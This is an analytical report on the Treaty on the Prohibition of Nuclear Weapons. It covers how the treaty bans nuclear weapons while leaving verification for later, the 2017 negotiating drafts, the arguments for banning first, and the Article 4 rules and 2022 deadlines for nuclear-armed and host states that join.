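# Ban First, Verify Later: Deferred Verification in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons

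## What the treaty bans and what it leaves undecided

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) bans its members from building, keeping, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and from having another country's nuclear weapons on their soil. A United Nations conference adopted the text in New York on 7 July 2017, by 122 votes to one, and it entered into force on 22 January 2021. By December 2026 it had 75 members, none of which had nuclear weapons.

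The treaty has twenty short articles, few of which deal with verification. Its bans apply to a state from the day it becomes a member, but members are only required to agree later on most of the means of confirming that an arsenal has been eliminated. Deferred verification means that a prohibition binds its members before they have agreed on how to check compliance. The drafters could put off more of this work because a good deal of verification was already in place. Since 1970, most countries have been bound by an older nuclear treaty that is backed by inspections.

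### The older treaty and its inspectors

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) divides its members into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. China, France, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States are in the first group because they had tested a nuclear device before 1967. All other members join as non-nuclear-weapon states, which promise under Article II not to receive nuclear weapons, make them or seek help in making them (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*).

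The five have lighter duties. They may not transfer weapons to anyone, or "assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to make its own. Like all other members, they must also negotiate in good faith towards disarmament under Article VI, which sets no deadline and provides for no inspections. The legal reference entry *Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* notes that inspections under the NPT apply only to the non-nuclear-weapon states, and only to their peaceful activities.

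Four more countries have nuclear weapons, but the NPT does not recognize them as nuclear-weapon states. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed it, and North Korea announced its withdrawal. The term "nuclear-armed states" therefore covers nine countries, while "nuclear-weapon states" covers five.

The inspectors come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based organisation that promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states do not turn it to weapons. These checks, called safeguards, resemble an audit. A state keeps records of its nuclear material and reports them to the agency. Inspectors then check the records by counting fuel assemblies, weighing and sampling material, and examining the seals and cameras they left on the last visit. The aim is to notice in time if enough material for one bomb goes missing. The IAEA's working figures for that amount are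 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

Article III of the NPT obliges every non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards. The standard contract is the *comprehensive safeguards agreement*, which follows a model in the IAEA document INFCIRC/153 and covers all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities. But routine inspections are limited to places where the state has declared nuclear material and, within those places, to agreed points where inspectors can measure it. The agency may ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it has hardly ever done so, and North Korea refused its request in 1993.

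Iraq had a comprehensive agreement in force while it worked on a bomb in secret, and the IAEA understood the scale of that work only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency responded with the *additional protocol*, a 1997 model text that each state is free to accept or decline. A state that accepts it must also report on its uranium mines, on fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, on workshops that make centrifuge parts and similar equipment, and on every building at a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit, usually with a day's notice and in some cases with two hours', and can wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium. Roughly, the protocol extends their work from checking what a state has declared to looking for what it has hidden. The IAEA concludes that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use only if the state has both the comprehensive agreement and the protocol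 in force.

### The prohibitions

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the whole TPNW. Under Article 1 each member undertakes "never under any circumstances" to:

- (a) develop, test, make, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives;
- (b) transfer them, or control over them, to anyone;
- (c) receive them, or control over them, from anyone;
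- (d) use them or threaten to use them;
- (e) help, encourage or induce anyone to do what the treaty forbids its members;
- (f) seek or accept such help;
- (g) allow anyone to station, install or deploy them on its territory.

A typical member has been a non-nuclear-weapon state under the NPT for decades, so items (a) to (c) repeat promises it had already made, partly in the same words. Later items add new bans. The NPT does not ban the use of nuclear weapons. As the United States and its allies read it, it also does not stop a country from hosting an ally's bombs if the ally keeps control of them. Item (g) bans such hosting.

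Item (e) goes furthest. In the NPT, the phrase about assisting and inducing serves only to keep states without nuclear weapons from getting them. In the TPNW, it covers help to anyone, including a nuclear-armed ally. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, an annual survey by the aid organisation Norwegian People's Aid, measures all 197 eligible states against the treaty, whether or not they have joined it. Its 2026 edition, funded by Austria (a TPNW member), lists 38 states whose conduct in 2025 conflicted with item (e), more than for any other ban. They include all 33 "umbrella states", which rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for their defence. Seven states hosted foreign nuclear weapons, contrary to item (g): Belarus, Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Türkiye and the United Kingdom.

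The scope of some of these terms is open to dispute. The UN's official record, *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, includes a statement by Cuba that "test" in item (a) covers subcritical experiments (which stop short of a chain reaction) and computer simulation, and that item (e) covers both the financing of banned activities and the transit of weapons through a member's territory. Article 16 prohibits reservations, so a member cannot exempt itself from any article, but other members need not share Cuba's view. The Ban Monitor interprets the testing ban more narrowly, as a ban on explosive testing, and on that basis finds that no state breached it in 2025.

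Inspectors would need instruments that can detect explosions to verify a ban on explosive tests, but they would need access to weapons laboratories and their computers to verify a ban on simulation. The treaty has no article of definitions to settle whether its ban covers simulation, and it also does not define "nuclear weapon" or "nuclear-weapon programme".

### Declarations and safeguards

Article 2 requires each member to send a declaration to the UN Secretary-General within 30 days of becoming bound, and the Secretary-General passes it on to the other members. The member must declare whether it ever had nuclear weapons and eliminated its programme before joining, whether it has any now, and whether another state's weapons are on its territory. The treaty bans having or hosting nuclear weapons, but it requires the last two declarations because a state may join while still doing either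 and get rid of the weapons afterwards under Article 4.

Nobody is responsible for checking these declarations. Cuba holds that they must also cover any other activity Article 1 prohibits, though Article 2 does not require this.

For members without nuclear weapons of their own, the IAEA does the only verification the treaty provides for. Article 3 requires these members to keep, at a minimum, the safeguards obligations they had when the treaty became binding on them. Any that lack a comprehensive safeguards agreement must begin negotiating one within 180 days and bring it into force within 18 months.

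Tonga, the newest member, acceded on 7 July 2026. The treaty became binding on it 90 days later, on 5 October, so its declaration fell due on 4 November. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's country page, *Tonga*, the country has had a comprehensive agreement since 1993 and has no additional protocol. Tonga therefore had nothing new to negotiate with the IAEA, and it can permanently remain without an additional protocol. A state that joined with a protocol in force would have to keep it. Each member must therefore keep the level of inspection it had on joining, with the comprehensive agreement as the minimum.

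States that had nuclear weapons after 7 July 2017 come under a stricter rule than Article 3. Their agreement with the IAEA must give "credible assurance" that the country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, which in the agency's practice requires an additional protocol or something similar. Critics have emphasized the gap between this rule and Article 3. South Africa built nuclear weapons but scrapped them long before 2017, so under the treaty it has the same safeguards duty as Austria, which never had any. States that host another country's nuclear weapons also come under Article 3, because the weapons are not theirs.

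### Settled and deferred

The table sets out what the negotiators fixed in 2017 beside what they handed on.

| Matter | Fixed in the text | Left for later |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions (Art. 1) | Seven bans, binding at once, no reservations | Disputed meanings, such as that of "test" |
| Declarations (Art. 2) | Due in 30 days; all members receive them | Any check on their accuracy |
| IAEA safeguards for members without weapons (Art. 3) | Existing obligations stay; comprehensive agreement as the minimum | Additional protocol, at each state's choice |
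| Deadline for destroying or removing weapons (Art. 4) | Weapons leave operational status immediately | The date itself, a task for the first meeting of members, which in 2022 chose ten years for destruction and 90 days for removing foreign weapons |
| Verifying authority (Art. 4) | A duty to designate one or more | Which body; if there is none when an armed state joins, the Secretary-General calls an extraordinary meeting |
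| Methods of verification | Nothing | Meetings of members, which may adopt protocols to the treaty |
| Standard of proof | Elimination must be "verified" and "irreversible"; "credible assurance" on nuclear material | What evidence would satisfy either word |
| Elimination plans (Art. 4) | Legally binding, with dates, and covering facilities as well as weapons | All other content, for the state and the authority to negotiate and the members to approve |
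| Cost (Art. 9) | The disarming state "should" pay | Any sharing of the bill |

Two of these entries are easy to misread. The protocols that members may adopt under Article 8 would supplement the TPNW and are unrelated to the IAEA's additional protocol, despite the shared name. "Credible assurance" applies to the safeguards agreement that a disarming state concludes with the IAEA, which covers nuclear material and activities. The treaty has no comparable phrase for warheads, so an authority that watched a state dismantle 200 of them would have no guidance in the text on how sure it had to be that none remained.

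### Membership in December 2026

Published counts of the treaty's members disagree, mainly because they date from different months. The UN listed 73 parties and 94 signatories in March 2025. The UN's daily report on its *2025 Treaty Event* (2025) shows that Ghana ratified and Kyrgyzstan signed on 26 September 2025. This made 74 parties and 95 signatories, which matches the James Martin Center's count for 10 March 2026. Tonga's accession, announced in the UN notice *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), brought the parties to 75. Gabon signed in September 2026.

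"Signatory" is also confusing, because some writers use it for every state that has signed and others only for those that have signed without ratifying. By December 2026, 96 states had signed, of which 70 had ratified and 26 had not. Another five (the Cook Islands, Mongolia, Niue, Sri Lanka and Tonga) had become parties without signing. Most news reports are therefore right to count 75 parties and 26 signatories, which add up to the 101 states in the Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026).

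The nine nuclear-armed states had an estimated 12,187 warheads between them at the start of 2026. According to the Ban Monitor, the number available for military use rose in 2025 for the ninth year running, to 9,745. None of these states has joined the treaty, and neither has any host state or any of the 43 countries whose conduct the Monitor found to conflict with at least one of its bans. The members were already doing what Article 1 requires when they joined, and none has yet had a warhead to dismantle or return to its owner. The gaps in the right-hand column of the table have not harmed the treaty so far, but they have also never been tested.

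The first review conference took place at UN headquarters in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with the South African ambassador Xolisa Mabhongo presiding. The Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times story *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026) that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it. The same report lists 75 parties, 26 signatories and 46 observers as attending, "almost 150" of the UN's 193 member nations. That count is probably too high, because 75 and 26 are the totals of all parties and all signatories, so either every one of them sent a delegation or the agency confused membership with attendance. Four of the parties (the Holy See, Palestine, the Cook Islands and Niue) are also not UN member states.

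The conference agreed on a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help, but postponed a trust fund for the same purpose. It also called on the nine nuclear-armed states, which were absent, to keep their weapons under human control as artificial intelligence enters command and early-warning systems. Member states still had work to do on verification nine years after they adopted the ban. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*, a report from the Vietnamese news agency, describes them stressing the need to "advance a nuclear disarmament verification mechanism".

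## Why the negotiators banned first

The 2017 negotiators could have worked from a text that included verification. One had existed in draft for twenty years, and most UN members had voted to open talks on a treaty of that kind. Two other approaches also had supporters, and even the word "ban" was unclear. According to *A Prohibition on Nuclear Weapons*, a guide that the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) co-published in February 2016, states for and against a ban did not clearly agree on what they were discussing.

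### Four ways to proceed

The most complete option was the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention. A group of lawyers, scientists and disarmament specialists wrote it in 1997, and Costa Rica sent it to the UN Secretary-General as a discussion draft. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of non-governmental groups, launched a revised version in 2007. Under the model text, nuclear-armed states would take their weapons off alert, withdraw them from deployment, separate the warheads from the missiles and remove the warheads' cores. The fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium that can sustain a nuclear explosion) would then pass to UN control. A new agency would inspect weapons plants and monitor the process with satellites and remote sensors.

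States without nuclear weapons would have taken on new duties too. The convention would have ended production of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium everywhere, so countries that extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel for civilian use would have had to stop. In 2007, 127 states voted for the General Assembly's annual resolution calling for talks on a convention. China, India, Pakistan and North Korea were among them, but they probably risked little, because France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed the idea.

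Those four, with China and many allies, preferred to go step by step. They wanted first to bring the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty into force, which in 2017 still required ratification by eight particular states, and to negotiate an end to producing fissile material for weapons. Each measure would bring its own means of verification. States without nuclear weapons would have had almost nothing new to do, since they had already promised not to build any. But neither step had progressed much since the 1990s. In the New Agenda Coalition's *Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2014), Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa complained that 13 disarmament steps agreed in 2000 remained largely unfulfilled and that disarmament had "taken on the appearance of a voluntary endeavour".

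The six wanted a "comprehensive and legally binding framework" with timelines and benchmarks. A framework agreement usually sets a goal and a procedure and leaves detailed duties to protocols that states join separately, as the 1992 climate convention did. In 2008 Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, had mentioned a set of separate, mutually reinforcing treaties as an alternative to a single convention. At the 2017 conference, Peace Depot, a Japanese non-governmental organisation, proposed a framework agreement on disarmament with the prohibition as one of its protocols. Its paper appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the nuclear weapon ban treaty negotiations*. The demands on a state without nuclear weapons would have depended on which protocols it joined. A nuclear-armed state could have joined the framework without breaking any rule, but it could also have declined to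 join any protocol.

A short ban was the fourth option. The British campaign group Article 36 (2014) argued that states could negotiate one without the nuclear-armed states and still achieve much, in practice as well as in principle. ICAN had the same aim. At the conference, a core group of Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and South Africa pressed for what Mukhatzhanova (2017), a non-proliferation specialist who wrote a history of the talks, calls a "lean" treaty. Cuba, Egypt, Iran and Venezuela wanted a time-bound disarmament programme alongside the prohibitions, but found little support.

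The short ban would change little for a typical state without nuclear weapons. According to a legal commentary that UNIDIR (2017) published before the final session, such states might take on no burdensome duties beyond those they already had. The states that would have had to change their policies were the allies of nuclear-armed states, and most of them stayed away. This made the ban quick to agree, but it also makes the 122 votes in favour weak evidence that states are willing to accept burdens for disarmament.

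### How a ban became the mandate

The short ban succeeded because the debate shifted to the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons. In 2010 the members of the NPT jointly expressed deep concern at the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of these weapons. *Negotiation of a Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty* (Ritchie, Borrie and Caughley, 2017) recounts how Norway took up the phrase and held a conference on those consequences in Oslo in March 2013. Mexico hosted a second in Nayarit in February 2014, and Austria a third in Vienna that December. Experts told the first two meetings that no state or international body could cope with the emergency after a single detonation. In October 2012, 34 states joined a statement on the same theme, and 155 joined one two years later. Diplomats came to call these efforts the *humanitarian initiative*.

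Debates about deterrence favour the governments that practise it and hold the relevant secrets, but a government without nuclear weapons can speak about burns, fallout and famine with as much authority as any other. India and Pakistan attended all three conferences on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons, the United Kingdom and the United States attended only the last, and the other five nuclear-armed states attended none.

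After Vienna, Austria circulated a pledge to "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons". A UN working group, which the armed states also avoided, recommended negotiations in 2016 by 68 votes to 22, with 19 abstentions. In December the General Assembly called a conference to negotiate a binding instrument "to prohibit nuclear weapons, leading towards their total elimination". This wording required the negotiators to prohibit the weapons and indicate a path to elimination, but not to work out that path in detail. Ramesh Thakur (2017), a scholar sympathetic to the ban, argued that none of this would have been necessary if the nuclear-weapon states had shown serious intent to disarm.

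### The verification text from May to July 2017

The conference had four weeks, one in March and three from 15 June to 7 July. No preparatory committee or expert group had worked on the issues beforehand. Egypt and others asked whether the treaty had to be finished that year, but the core group did not want to go back to the General Assembly for more time. Mukhatzhanova writes that the group expected disagreements to grow and the political opening to close.

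Delegations disagreed early on over how much verification to include. Chile, Sweden and Uganda addressed the question in a working paper, *Need for a verification mechanism at this stage* (2017). The conference president, Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica, circulated a first draft, the United Nations' *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), on 22 May. A second, the United Nations' *Draft Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), followed on 27 June. The table compares both drafts with the adopted text.

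| Point | 22 May | 27 June | 7 July (adopted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining while armed | No provision, so the state would breach the possession ban at once | Allowed, but with no exception to the possession ban | Allowed, with an express exception to the possession ban |
| Time for destruction | None | "As soon as possible" | As soon as possible, within a deadline that the first meeting of members sets |
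| Elimination plan | Possible subject of later protocols | Due 60 days after the state's declaration | Legally binding; due 60 days after the treaty binds the state; members approve it |
| Verifier for an armed member | None | Members "may" designate an authority | Members "shall" designate one |
| State that disarmed before joining | IAEA checks nuclear material and installations, with full access to weapons-programme sites | IAEA checks nuclear material | Designated authority checks the whole programme; IAEA safeguards cover nuclear material |
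| Past weapons count if held after | 5 December 2001 | No date | 7 July 2017 |

The May draft took South Africa as its model, because the IAEA had checked that country after it dismantled its weapons. The draft had a detailed article for states that disarmed before joining, but for states that joined with their weapons it provided only that members "may" consider further measures later, possibly as protocols. The cut-off date of 5 December 2001 was meant to spare South Africa, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine a second round of checks on weapons they had given up in the 1990s.

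Mukhatzhanova set out the weaknesses of this draft in a second paper in the UNIDIR volume. The clause on access came from an IAEA report on South Africa, where it described visits made after the agency had finished its main check. It was too narrow for the main check itself, because inspectors looking for hidden material need access to places that the state has not connected with its weapons programme. She preferred that states disarm before joining, since the IAEA could handle that with existing tools. If armed states could join, the drafters had to say what would start the talks on dismantlement, who would conduct them and by when. They also had to reconcile joining with the ban on possession, or a state would be left "in compliance" for years while it negotiated.

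Many delegations nevertheless wanted a duty to destroy existing arsenals, according to the United Nations' *Obligations of States Parties Should Include Destroying Existing Nuclear Arsenals, Speakers Say* (2017). Austria's delegate was more worried about whether the text could be implemented and verified, and he favoured the usual terms of similar treaties. The 27 June draft partly addressed these concerns. Whyte Gómez explained that she had deliberately kept the new articles on nuclear-armed states simple and that they needed more work. She also kept the option of later protocols, including talks with states outside the treaty, because, according to the United Nations record, many delegations had thought it "appropriate, prudent and wise".

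Two days later Acheson (2017), in *Dealing with disarmament in the prohibition treaty*, a newsletter for delegates and campaigners, pointed to loopholes. An armed member could interpret "as soon as possible" as allowing it to take as long as it liked. New Zealand had objected that such a member would be violating the ban on possession with the treaty's permission. A state that disarmed before joining would have to account for its nuclear material but for nothing else in its weapons programme. Acheson thought negotiators could either tighten the articles or drop the terms of disarmament from the treaty and authorise later meetings to agree them with each armed state.

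On 29 and 30 June a small group under Ireland reworked the articles on verification and entry. Delegations then had little more than a day to consult their capitals, and Whyte Gómez resisted further amendments. The conference kept the entire draft, restoring only some language on help for victims, according to the United Nations' *Conference to Negotiate Legally Binding Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapons Decides to Retain* (2017). It adopted the treaty on 7 July, with the Netherlands voting against. The adopted text closes the three loopholes that Acheson listed by making an exception for possession, requiring a deadline and extending checks to the whole programme, but it leaves later meetings to decide how long the deadline is, who verifies and by what methods.

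Over six weeks the negotiators added duties for nuclear-armed members, so verification was not simply pushed further into the future. But the text also became weaker in one respect. The May draft gave the IAEA a right of access to weapons-programme sites, and neither later version has an equivalent, so a future verifier will have to negotiate access with the state it inspects.

### The case for deferral

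Supporters of banning first have four main arguments for leaving verification until later. Some of these arguments depend much more than others on a nuclear-armed state eventually changing its mind about its weapons.

The first reason is that the states with the weapons and the knowledge did not take part in the negotiations. Mukhatzhanova's UNIDIR paper argues that a detailed disarmament text needs the participation of the states that will disarm, and that techniques for verifying warhead dismantlement were mostly not ready. A text that prescribed too much might also have put the armed states off for good. This is a sound reason not to write a dismantlement procedure during three weeks of talks in New York.

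The absence of the nuclear-armed states does not explain everything the negotiators left open. Without access to warhead designs, they could still have decided how sure a verifier must be that no warheads remain. Nor did absence alone settle the dispute over the additional protocol, the IAEA's stronger inspection agreement. Sweden, Switzerland and others wanted to require it of all members, but Argentina, Brazil and Egypt, which took part in the talks, refused. The absence of many of the protocol's strongest advocates tipped the balance, but members without nuclear weapons could have accepted that standard for themselves without help from an armed state. Disagreement among the participants and a lack of time explain these gaps better.

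The argument also depends on the first armed state to join bringing the missing expertise. That state would know its own weapons best and would have an interest in light inspections. Mukhatzhanova asked whether the other members would have the expertise to negotiate with it effectively. If no armed state ever joins, the lack of expertise will remain but do no harm.

The second argument is that there was nothing to verify yet. IAEA inspectors were already checking the nuclear material of members without weapons, and a warhead inspectorate would have had no warheads to inspect. This is the strongest of the four arguments as long as no armed state joins, because it doesn't depend on anyone changing their mind, but it fails once an armed state does join. Mukhatzhanova expected the dismantlement rules to be "tantamount to an entire treaty" and to need a dedicated organisation to run them, whereas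 the adopted text gives the new member 60 days to submit a plan. Deferral saves the members money now but leaves the work until they have the least time to do it.

The third argument is that arsenals differ. North Korea has a few dozen warheads and Russia several thousand, and some armed states may not know exactly how much fissile material their military plants have made. A uniform procedure might suit neither small programmes nor large ones. The adopted treaty therefore has each armed member negotiate its own plan.

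Mukhatzhanova raised the same differences as a problem with waiting. If members negotiate a protocol with the first armed state to join, it may not suit the second, and members would then have to impose it anyway or start again. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which she describes as the preferred model for nuclear disarmament, has a single verification annex that covers every state with chemical weapons. A common core of definitions and inspection rights, with an individual plan for each state, would have been compatible with varied arsenals. The differences between arsenals matter only once at least two armed states have decided to join, so they were the least urgent reason for leaving verification open in 2017.

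### Stigma before disarmament

The fourth argument is that disarmament would follow once nuclear weapons had been made illegitimate. The treaty's supporters did not expect it to remove any warheads soon. They wanted first to make it harder for governments to base their defence on nuclear weapons. Their opponents understood this aim. According to *Setting the record straight* (2018), a reply to the treaty's sceptics, the most fundamental objection to the treaty is that it delegitimises nuclear deterrence.

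In the 2017 UNIDIR study, Nick Ritchie, a political scientist at the University of York, and colleagues call the treaty's adoption a milestone in delegitimising nuclear weapons, but say its authority "will not automatically affect the behaviour" of the states outside it. In their account, the 122 states that voted for the treaty must first ratify it, taking ratifications well beyond the 50 needed for entry into force. Members must then help allies of nuclear-armed states work out what joining would involve, and press the armed states for interim measures such as taking weapons off alert and developing verification methods. At that stage the armed states need only accept some restraint, without yet giving up their weapons.

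The account also allows for effects that don't depend on the armed states, such as an ally that stops hosting foreign weapons or a country that loses interest in building its own. But eliminating arsenals is the last step, and there Ritchie's argument depends fully on a change of mind. *A hegemonic nuclear order* (Ritchie 2019) gives a reason to doubt that stigma alone can produce that change. It treats the nuclear order as a structure of power, in the sense of the international relations theorist Robert Cox, and uses this idea to explain the ban treaty's meaning and its limits. If power keeps the weapons in place, disapproval from states with little power has to work through something else, such as voters or allies in the armed states.

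In *Dual-Track Nuclear Disarmament* (2026), Stephen Herzog, a scholar of nuclear arms control, builds a theory of institutional design from this sequence by comparing the TPNW with the NPT and the test-ban treaty. Many earlier agreements were meant to achieve their main aims once they entered into force. In his account, the TPNW instead combines a campaign to stigmatise nuclear weapons with the gradual building of institutions through which states can later disarm and have their disarmament verified. This takes longer and gives civil society a larger role. He concludes that critics who fault the treaty for lacking a verification mechanism, dismantled warheads and nuclear-armed supporters usually misread its purpose.

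Herzog is right that a missing inspectorate does not prove that the design has failed, since the design leaves the inspectorate for later. But a long-term plan with no deadline can be defended against any amount of disappointing evidence, including the continued absence of the armed states and their allies, and Herzog leaves open whether the plan will end in disarmament.

The stigma track works only if it changes an armed government's mind, and outsiders may not see that happening until late. Members can pursue the institution-building track whether or not anyone intends to disarm, by choosing a verifier, settling a standard of proof and testing inspection methods, and the results are visible at each meeting. On Herzog's account, critics would therefore judge the treaty more fairly by whether members have built anything on this second track than by the warhead count. The deadlines members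 set in 2022 count in their favour, but calls at the 2026 review conference to advance a verification mechanism suggest that much remains to be done.

Verification might also be easier once a state has decided to give up its nuclear weapons. Philippe and Mian (2022) expect such a state to go through deep political, legal and institutional changes, which inspectors could use as evidence alongside counts of warheads and material. If so, procedures written in 2017 for a suspicious and secretive state might have suited a state that had renounced its weapons badly. This is a good reason to defer them, but it assumes the most favourable case, in which the state does change this deeply.

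A government could also join under financial or military pressure while part of its weapons establishment remained unconvinced, or a later government could want the weapons back. The negotiators foresaw that a member might change its mind. The May and June drafts let a state leave on three months' notice, but the adopted treaty requires twelve. Some delegations wanted no right of withdrawal.

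## What a nuclear-armed state must do to join

A nuclear-armed state can join the TPNW in two ways. It can dismantle its whole weapons programme, join, and then have an international body confirm that the programme is gone. Or it can join while still armed and destroy its weapons under a plan that the other members approve. Malaysia and New Zealand, which chaired the working group on Article 4, call these routes *eliminate then join* and *join then eliminate* in the United Nations (2025) transcript of the third meeting of members. A state that hosts another country's nuclear weapons must have them removed from its territory.

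Which rules apply depends on a state's situation on the day the treaty takes effect for it, 90 days after it deposits its ratification with the UN Secretary-General. In the table, "authority" means the competent international authority, which Article 4 puts in charge of negotiating and verifying elimination but does not name.

| | Eliminate then join, Art. 4(1) | Join then eliminate, Art. 4(2)–(3) | Host state, Art. 4(4) |
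|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Had nuclear weapons after 7 July 2017 and eliminated the whole programme before the treaty bound it | Has nuclear weapons | Has another state's nuclear weapons on its territory |
| Documents due | Declaration within 30 days | Declaration within 30 days; elimination plan within 60 | Declaration within 30 days; another after removal |
| Deadline for the weapons | None, since they are gone | Ten years, with an extension of up to five | 90 days |
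| IAEA agreement | Talks start within 180 days; in force within 18 months | Talks start by the day the state completes its plan; in force 18 months after they start | Ordinary rules of Article 3 |
| Who decides | The authority verifies and reports to members | The authority negotiates the plan; members approve it | Nobody |
| What ends the duty | Unclear; the IAEA agreement stays | The state's own final declaration; the IAEA agreement stays | The state's own declaration |

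### Eliminate then join

A state that eliminates its nuclear weapons before joining has no obligations under the treaty while it does so. It can set its own pace or change its mind, and it ratifies only when it has closed or converted its last weapons plant. Once bound by the treaty, it must declare that it used to have nuclear weapons, negotiate an IAEA agreement strong enough to rule out undeclared nuclear material, and cooperate with the authority.

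Article 4(1) sets no deadline for the authority to finish its work. The authority must report to the members, but they do not have to vote on the report. The state must report to every meeting until it has fulfilled its obligations, but it does not have to file a final declaration. The text therefore does not specify who decides that the obligations have been fulfilled. In practice, a favourable report that no member challenged would probably be enough.

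South Africa is the closest precedent. Austria's delegate told the 2025 meeting that the IAEA's work there corresponded to this route and that members should draw on it. The cut-off date exempts South Africa itself from Article 4(1). The treaty became binding on South Africa on 22 January 2021, according to ICAN's *South Africa*. Its only special duty after that was to mention its former weapons in its Article 2 declaration.

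Read literally, Article 4 also leaves a gap between the two routes. Suppose a state dismantles its last warhead in 2027 and joins in 2028 with its warhead factory still standing. Article 4(1) does not cover the state because it has not eliminated its whole programme, and Article 4(2) does not because it no longer has any weapons. The state would then fall under Article 3, like a country that never had nuclear weapons. It could not lawfully build weapons there, but no article would oblige it to close or convert the factory. A future drafter could avoid this by applying the plan requirement to any state that has not finished eliminating its programme.

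### Join then eliminate

A state that joins while it still has nuclear weapons must "immediately remove them from operational status". The treaty does not define this phrase, which could mean anything from standing down launch crews to storing warheads far from their missiles.

Article 4(2) makes an exception only to Article 1(a), which bans making and possessing nuclear weapons. A joining state may keep its warheads until it destroys them, but the exception would be hard to read as permission to build more. The ban on using or threatening to use nuclear weapons applies from the first day of membership, so a government that relies on deterrence has to give up that policy years before it destroys its last warhead.

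The ban on transferring nuclear weapons also applies as soon as the treaty binds a state. In the 1990s Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia for dismantling. A nuclear-armed state that wanted another country to dismantle its warheads would apparently have to ship them before the treaty bound it.

The Article 2 declaration does not have to give the number of weapons. The first detailed document is the elimination plan, which must include dates and cover the weapons and all related facilities. The state sends this plan either to the members or to the authority. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to eliminate nuclear weapons* calls this version a draft, because the authority then negotiates the plan with the state on the members' behalf and submits the result to the next meeting for approval.

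Sixty days is very little time to write such a plan, but the state chooses when to ratify. It can draft the plan beforehand and discuss it informally with members, so the limit mainly affects a government that joins in a hurry.

Two terms could cause trouble in the negotiations. The plan must cover the whole "nuclear-weapon programme", an undefined term, and New Zealand told the 2025 meeting that researchers had done only limited work on what it includes. Elimination must also be "irreversible". New Zealand, which paid for a set of studies on Article 4, proposed treating disarmament as irreversible when it makes rearming as slow, costly and difficult as possible. On that view, a plan need not make rebuilding impossible, which no plan could do for a country that keeps its scientists. But the authority and the state would still have to agree on how many years of delay are enough.

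Under Article 4, members vote on the plan but are not required to vote on whether the state has carried it out. The state must open talks with the IAEA by the day it completes the plan and bring the agreement into force within 18 months. It then sends the Secretary-General a declaration that it has fulfilled its obligations. The declaration has no due date and does not need anyone's approval. Members who want a final say would have to write one into the plan.

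The IAEA agreement also comes late. Article 3, which makes other members keep the safeguards they already have, does not apply to a state that joins armed. The TPNW does not require such a state to have any IAEA safeguards until its new agreement enters into force, and until then checks on its nuclear material depend on the plan. By contrast, a state that disarms before joining must have a stronger agreement in force within 18 months of becoming bound.

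### Host states

A host state that joins must declare the foreign weapons within 30 days, "ensure the prompt removal" of them within 90, and then declare that it has done so. It does not need a plan or anyone's approval. No one is assigned to check the removal, because Article 4(6) limits the authority's work to states that have or had weapons of their own. Members would have to rely on the host's declaration unless the owner confirmed the removal.

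A host state cannot fulfil its duty to have the weapons removed on its own, because the owner controls them. If Belarus joined and Russia was slow to remove its weapons, Belarus would be the one in breach. A careful host would have the weapons removed before it ratified, and would then have none to declare.

The Ban Monitor counts the United Kingdom as a host as well as a nuclear-armed state. If the country joined, it would have 90 days to return any American weapons and up to ten years to destroy its own.

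### The deadlines set in 2022

Article 4 left both time limits to the first meeting of members, which adopted them in Vienna on 22 June 2022. The United Nations' *Report of the first Meeting of States Parties* (2022) gives them as "a maximum upper limit of 10 years" for destroying nuclear weapons and "a maximum period of 90 days" for removing them from a host state. The ten-year limit applies to the weapons, while the plan sets the dates for factories and laboratories.

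The decision does not specify when either period starts. The most natural reading is that both start on the day the treaty becomes binding on the state, because Article 4 counts its other early deadlines, such as the 60 days for submitting the plan, from that day. The Hiroshima Peace Media Center also reported that a state would have ten years after it joined. But the decision links the ten years to the "legally binding, time-bound plan" as well, and no such plan exists until members vote to approve it. A disarming state could argue that its ten years begin with that vote, which might give it two more years.

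The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem. Its verification annex, reproduced in acts.co.za's *Implementation of Geneva Conventions Act, 2012* (2012), allows ten years "after the entry into force of this Convention" to destroy the most dangerous category of weapons. TPNW members could settle the starting point with one sentence in each plan. The uncertainty matters less for host states, because they have no plan and the only sensible starting point is the day the treaty binds them.

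Article 4 does not mention extensions, but the 2022 decision allows up to five more years for destruction. A regular meeting or a review conference may grant the extension "to overcome unexpected difficulties in the disarmament process". The state must specify the length of the extension, explain in detail what went wrong, and submit a revised plan. It may request only the time it strictly needs. The five-year maximum suggests that a state cannot receive several extensions and that 15 years is the outer limit.

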